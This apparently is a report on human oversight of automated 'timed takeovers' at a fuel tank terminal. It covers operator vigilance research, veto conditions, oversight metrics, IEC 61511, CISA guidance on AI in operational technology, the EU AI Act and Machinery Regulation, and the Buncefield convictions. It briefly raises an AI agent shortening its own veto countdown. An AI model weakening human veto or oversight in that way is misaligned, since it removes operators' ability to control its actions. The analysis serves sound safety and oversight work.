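In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including rare faults they did not foresee. But the operator gets less practice, because the routine work that kept up their skills is now automated. They also have to watch a process that hardly ever goes wrong, which people do badly over long periods.

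The Idaho results support the part of the argument about attention, at least for people with little experience. They cannot show a loss of skill, because each person used all four modes in every session and so had about the same skill in each. They do show that practice helps, since the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, even though everybody had trained beforehand. Participants met two faults every 20 minutes, while a tank operator might meet a stuck valve once in several years. None of the experiments here retested people after months without practice.

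A timed takeover avoids part of Bainbridge's problem, because the urgent action no longer depends on the operator. But the operator must still judge when that action is wrong, which can take more knowledge than closing the valve. An operator who has only watched the valve close correctly has had no practice recognising when it should stay open.

### When an unused veto counts as control

An owner or supplier might say that people control a timed takeover because somebody could have stopped it. For a particular takeover, that is reasonable only if five conditions held:

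| Condition | How it could fail at the tank |
|---|---|
| The operator was reachable | The operator was asleep, or the link had failed |
| The operator understood the action | The message did not mention that a pump would stop too |
| There was enough time | The message appeared one minute before the valve closed |
| The operator had the authority to stop it | A veto needed a supervisor's password |
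| The operator would not suffer for stopping it | The company had disciplined the last person who used the veto |

If each of the five conditions held in 90% of takeovers (an invented figure), independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. Humans would have no real control in the other 41%, even though the company usually met each condition.

An operator who can be reached may still overlook the message. *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I* warns that operators may fail to notice key information already on their displays. Operators with the authority to stop the action also need the practical ability to do so. A paper co-written by Mumaw, of NASA's Ames Research Center, says two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents happened because the crews could not overcome the effects of an automatic flight control system.

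Operators find it harder to understand what is happening when the automation is already responding to a fault. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, describes a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, which found that supervisors often let problems grow because they did not know how their own commands would interfere with the automatic correction.

Dekker and Woods also studied why people who are free to intervene might not do so. They gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. In one scenario, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude as it was about to cross a stream of other traffic. The controllers considered taking charge of all the nearby aircraft, then only the closest ones, then issuing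 a warning. They found a problem with each option, could not agree, and finally wondered whether they had to do anything.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Intervening early is hard to justify because there is little evidence of a problem, and by the time the evidence is clear there may be too little time to act. The study was small and had no time limit, so it shows how experts reason about the problem but not how often they would fail. Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm at a fixed limit does not solve the double bind, and recommend that the automation continuously report how hard it is working to keep the process on target. At the terminal, a message that the inlet valve has taken longer to close on each of the last five deliveries would give the operator a reason to act before any countdown began.

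The double bind also applies to a veto. At the tank, an operator who vetoes at minute 26 without having diagnosed the fault has 24 minutes until the overflow, and the backup valve needs three of them to close. A veto at minute 5 leaves plenty of time, but the operator may not yet have evidence that would convince a manager. If the operator vetoes the closure and the tank overflows, the log will record who vetoed it and when, whereas if the operator does nothing and the system needlessly stops a delivery, people will probably blame the system. An operator who fears blame may therefore let a wrong action go ahead. The company can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance not to punish anyone for a veto that was reasonable on the evidence available, even if it turns out to be wrong.

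### The case against requiring approval

Requiring approval for every action is one response to these weaknesses, but the tank then overflows if nobody answers. That outcome doesn't seem any more under human control than letting the system close the valve.

The choice can be put in numbers. Let a be the chance that nobody is available. As in the threshold rule, p is the probability that the fault is real, D the harm avoided by acting on a real fault, and F the harm of acting without one. Suppose that a countdown makes people who are present less careful, so that they let a wrong action through more often than if they had to approve it, and call the increase δ. If they handle real faults equally well in both arrangements, the countdown does less harm on average when

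a[pD − (1 − p)F] > (1 − a)(1 − p)δF

The left side is the benefit of acting when nobody is there, and the right side is the cost of less careful checking when somebody is. Take a as 10% and use the earlier invented costs:

- **Closing the backup valve, with p at 69%.** The left side is about $137,000. Even if people who would have refused every wrong closure now let all of them through (δ = 1), the right side is only about $5,600.
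- **Trying to free the inlet valve, with p at 90%.** The left side is $4,000 and the right side is $45,000 × δ. The countdown is better only if it makes people less than about 9 percentage points more likely to let a wrong repair through.

Whether approval makes people more careful therefore hardly matters for the backup valve, but it could determine whether the repair should require approval. The question is still unanswered. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 20% miss rate from a 29% one would take roughly 350 wrong actions in each arrangement, and the drone experiment had about 15 for each version of the software. Until better evidence exists, an owner should require approval for actions like the repair, where a modest loss of attention would change which arrangement is better.

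### Measures a reviewer can collect

The most obvious measure, the share of vetoes that were correct, can be misleading on its own. Suppose a company has 140 pieces of equipment with the pair of partly independent detectors from the earlier example. In a year they start about 200 countdowns, 137 for real faults and 63 for false alarms. For simplicity, assume that the action is right whenever the fault is real. Operators veto 20 of the actions:

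| | Vetoed | Went ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 2 | 135 | 137 |
| False alarm | 18 | 45 | 63 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the operators' 20 vetoes, 18 were correct (90%), but they stopped only 18 of the 63 wrong actions (29%). About 32% of all 200 pending actions were wrong, compared with 25% of the 180 that went ahead. The lack of a veto is therefore only slight evidence that an action was right, and a company that reported only the 90% would make its oversight look far better than it was.

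A reviewer also has to decide what counts as a correct veto. An operator who vetoes an automatic valve closure because a technician is about to close the valve by hand is right, even though the fault is real. Dekker and Woods point out that an early intervention can remove the evidence of whether it was necessary. If the operator vetoes the closure and slows the delivery instead, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The reviewer should therefore judge the veto from the readings available at the time, preferably before learning how the event ended.

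Other measures show which of the five conditions is failing:

- **Actions taken in silence.** Count the takeovers in which nobody sent a command or an acknowledgement, and use the screen logs to separate empty desks from busy ones. If most silent takeovers happen at empty desks, the company cannot claim that operators were choosing to let the system act.
- **Time to notice.** Measure how long operators take to open the tank's display after the countdown starts, separately from how long they then take to decide. The drone results suggest that much of the delay may come before they know there is anything to decide.
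- **Time left at each veto.** If most vetoes arrive in the last minute, operators may need more time or a clearer message.
- **What happened to the people who vetoed.** Compare the number of vetoes before and after the company criticised somebody for using one. A sudden fall would suggest that operators have stopped feeling free to object.
- **Performance after a gap.** Time operators in a drill after six months without practice and again the next day. A large improvement overnight would mean that their skills had faded.

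Normal operation at most sites will produce too few events to measure any of this. In the example, each piece of equipment starts only about 1.4 countdowns a year. The company can combine the records of many sites, but it also needs drills in which the announced action is wrong. A supervisor could block the real command and have the system announce that it will close the backup valve on a tank that is not filling. The operator passes by vetoing the action and giving the right reason.

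These drills should also include correct countdowns, and the reviewer should count how often operators veto them by mistake. Otherwise, operators may learn that vetoing everything is the quickest way to pass, and they may then stop the system from closing the backup valve when the inlet valve really is stuck.

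## Legal duties and responsibility for an unanswered decision

Engineering standards, government guidance and EU law each cover parts of a timed takeover, but only some of them bind the owner. Giving operators a working veto does not guarantee that a company complies with the law, and a safety trip can be lawful even if it operates without human approval.

### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Neither is a law, but they become binding when a contract or licence names them, or when a law requires good engineering practice and inspectors use the standards to judge it. British inspectors use IEC 61511 this way, so the owner of a British terminal who departs from it must show that another method is as safe.

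The owner first works out how far each automatic safety function must reduce the risk. The result is a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail when the plant needs it. For functions needed no more than about once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
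| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be separate enough that a failure of the ordinary controls cannot disable it. It also lets the owner claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from protection that runs on the ordinary controller, unless the owner builds that controller to the safety standard.

Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks once in five years and the owner will accept one overflow in 10,000 years (both figures are invented). Protection must then make overflows 2,000 times rarer than stuck valves. A takeover run by the ordinary controller can provide a factor of 10, so the safety trip must provide the remaining factor of 200, which requires SIL 2. Without the takeover, the trip would have to provide the full factor of 2,000, which requires SIL 3. The takeover doesn't count toward the reduction if the fault began in the controller that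 runs its timer.

A veto counts against the takeover under these standards, because analysts have to include the cases in which an operator vetoes a necessary closure. If the equipment fails 1% of the time and operators wrongly veto 5% of necessary closures, the takeover fails about 6% of the time, which is still less than one in ten. If they wrongly veto 10%, it fails about 11% of the time and no longer qualifies for the tenfold credit.

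### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and eight other agencies, across seven countries, is voluntary. The NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency that co-wrote it, says owners are encouraged to take the main measures.

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend adding points where a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state. They also recommend a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

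The guidance mainly covers machine learning and AI agents, although owners may also apply it to simpler automation. If an AI agent chose the action at the tank, a veto window would probably not meet the guidance. Engineers generally use "in the loop" for management by consent and "on the loop" for management by exception.

The advice on oversight has no rule for an operator who does not answer. At an unstaffed site, falling back to ordinary automation partly fills that gap, because the terminal can still take its tested default action.

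An owner who ignored voluntary guidance may still have to explain why after an accident, since a court can treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it probably does not cover the tank system as described. The Act applies to software that infers its outputs, whereas the system's timer follows fixed rules written by engineers. The system could come under the Act if a trained model determined whether the fault was real, or if an agent chose the action.

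Even then, the duty of human oversight applies only to high-risk systems. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is through a list of uses, which includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil is not on the list, so AI at a fuel terminal probably would not qualify this way, although a terminal for heating oil might be a borderline case. The same AI could be high-risk at a waterworks.

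The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The regulation's explanatory text excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance. A recovery agent might still qualify even if its supplier calls it a "performance optimiser", because its failure could endanger people.

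The other route covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The regulation postponed the dates for both routes and moved machinery to its own rules:

| Use of AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as some equipment for explosive atmospheres | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
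| Safety components of machinery | 2 August 2027 | Equivalent requirements in the machinery rules, due by 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanatory text, the exemption also covers later units of the same model. If a supplier sold the first unit in 2027 before the deadline, a private gas company could therefore buy another in 2029 that need not meet the oversight duty. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of this exemption.

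It may still be unclear whether an unusual system counts as high-risk. The EU consulted on draft guidelines in May and June 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

### Whether a veto satisfies Article 14

The oversight duty is in Article 14 of the Act. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

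- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Suppose an AI agent ran the countdown at a site where Article 14 applied. An operator could override the valve closure until the countdown ended, and could reverse it later by taking back control. Refusing a late veto might also be acceptable, because a half-closed valve with fuel still flowing is not a safe state.

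A veto button alone would not be enough, since the operator also has to understand the action and its likely effects. According to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system should help the person decide if, when and how to intervene and, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. An agent that could shorten its own countdown would conflict with the guidance on limits.

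Article 14 sets no minimum time for a veto and does not forbid action when nobody answers. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The owner of an unstaffed site therefore has a good argument for a timed takeover, because waiting for approval could itself cause an accident.

A company cannot use the same argument to excuse poor staffing. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Leaving the desk empty every night is hard to reconcile with that requirement. These duties do not yet apply, so it is unclear how courts will treat an operator's failure to respond.

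### The Machinery Regulation and the robot

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. A robot that drives itself to the backup valve counts as machinery. The valve itself may also count, depending on how its maker builds and sells it.

The regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising such a machine. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function, a remote connection that sends the supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

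Under the European Union regulation, the robot has to stop if the link fails, so the terminal cannot rely on it to close the backup valve after a complete communication failure. The regulation is less clear about a working link and a sleeping supervisor. It describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch all the time, but the robot must alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention. It does not specify what the robot should do if the supervisor does not respond. Stopping in a safe position is the cautious choice, especially since the robot's control system has to perform its safety functions without the supervisor's help.

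The rule is clearer for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically and immediately if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. This is close to a timed takeover in which the law sets the default action.

A veto window for the remote operator does not protect people near the robot. The robot must work in an enclosed, guarded area, detect people and obstacles, or do both where the risk requires it. The regulation has a general rule on warning signals before a machine starts, but it applies to mobile machines only when they reverse. The terminal should still give a local warning before every mission, because people near the robot may not know that the remote operator has approved it.

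### The Buncefield convictions

English courts have dealt with a tank that overflowed when both its alarm and its automatic protection failed. At about 3:00 am on 11 December 2005, a level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London. The reading stayed below the alarm limits, so no alarm alerted the supervisor. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the delivery but did not work. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

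The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. British regulators later found that the supplier had not explained this and that nobody had fitted the padlock. They also found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the months before the fire, and criticised the supervisors' workload.

In July 2010 a court fined five companies:

| Company | Role | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the depot's day-to-day operations | £3.6 million |
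| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Legal operator of the site with the tank | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran a neighbouring site and pipelines | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed the switch | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | £1,000 |

English courts consider a company's means when setting a fine, so the small fines do not prove that the last two companies bore little blame. In a separate civil case in 2009, the High Court held Total liable for the negligence of the supervisor on duty.

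The Buncefield case shows that a failed response in the control room does not excuse the companies that designed, installed and ran the protection. Buncefield had no countdown, however, and another country's courts might divide responsibility differently. The official investigation also recommended automatic overfill protection that is separate from the tank gauge and meets IEC 61511. A British terminal operator would therefore find it hard to defend relying only on a timed takeover that uses the tank gauge.

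### Responsibility for the tank

A fair division of responsibility depends on what each party controlled and knew. The table applies this principle to four hypothetical overflows, leaving aside the safety trip. Its judgements are ethical and practical, since legal liability varies between countries.

| What went wrong | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|
| The designer set a 50-minute wait, and the operator was asleep | The designer, and the owner if it approved the limit without checking |
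| The owner left one person on duty for 16 hours and skipped the valve tests | The owner |
| The supplier knew that a software update could stop the timer but did not warn the owner | The supplier |
| A rested, trained operator vetoed a closure they knew was necessary, to finish a delivery early | The operator, and the owner if it rewarded staff for doing so |

In the first case, the sleeping operator is not the main cause, because the designer installed the takeover for exactly that situation. The time limit needs a written calculation and a named approver, because otherwise the designer can say the owner chose the limit and the owner can say it came with the software.

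The owner will often carry the largest share of responsibility because it controls staffing, maintenance and training. It may also take on a manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation, either by building a machine for its own use or by substantially modifying one. A software change can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A longer time limit would therefore not automatically qualify.

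An absent operator is to blame only for failing to do what they could reasonably have done. An operator who leaves the desk without calling an available replacement breaches their duty. If an operator misses an alarm during a permitted break and there is no replacement, the owner is at fault. The operator's silence does not show that they accepted responsibility for the automatic action, for the same reason that it does not show consent.

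A supplier is responsible for defects and for missing instructions, as with the Buncefield padlock. CISA and its partners advise owners to use their contracts to require details of AI features, and to keep control over when those features are on. They also want suppliers to disclose signs that their AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person will be able to claim for a defect without proving the manufacturer was negligent.

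### Records an investigator needs

The valve's position and the time it closed are not enough to reconstruct an unanswered decision. An investigator would also need these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Original sensor readings, and any difference between the clocks at the terminal and control room | Whether the fault was real and when the countdown began |
| Delivery and display of each alarm, with a copy of the screen | Whether the operator could have seen and understood it |
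| Every acknowledgement, command and veto, with times sent and received | Whether someone responded and whether the terminal accepted it |
| The time limit in force, its calculation, and all changes to it | Who chose the wait and why |
| Staff rosters, hours worked, breaks and handover notes | Whether the owner provided someone able to respond |
| Tests, drills, repairs and earlier takeovers | Whether the owner knew of a weakness |
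| Contracts, instructions and supplier warnings | Who knew about a defect or had agreed to prevent it |
| The AI's version, inputs, proposals and rejected plans | What the AI did and what it showed the operator |

The AI also needs its own identity in the log. CISA and its partners recommend keeping that identity distinct from those of users and other machines, so that an investigator can tell the AI's commands from an operator's.

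The European Union requires machines to support a five-year log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale. For self-learning machines, software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year. Both sets of records exist only to show regulators that the machine meets the rules, so an owner cannot assume that they will contain all the evidence needed for an accident investigation.

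Keeping records for one year can also be too short. The High Court ruled on Buncefield more than three years after the explosion, and the criminal fines came more than a year after that. The owner should keep the full record of each takeover until any investigation and the period for legal claims have ended, and store a copy away from the terminal in case a fire destroys the original.
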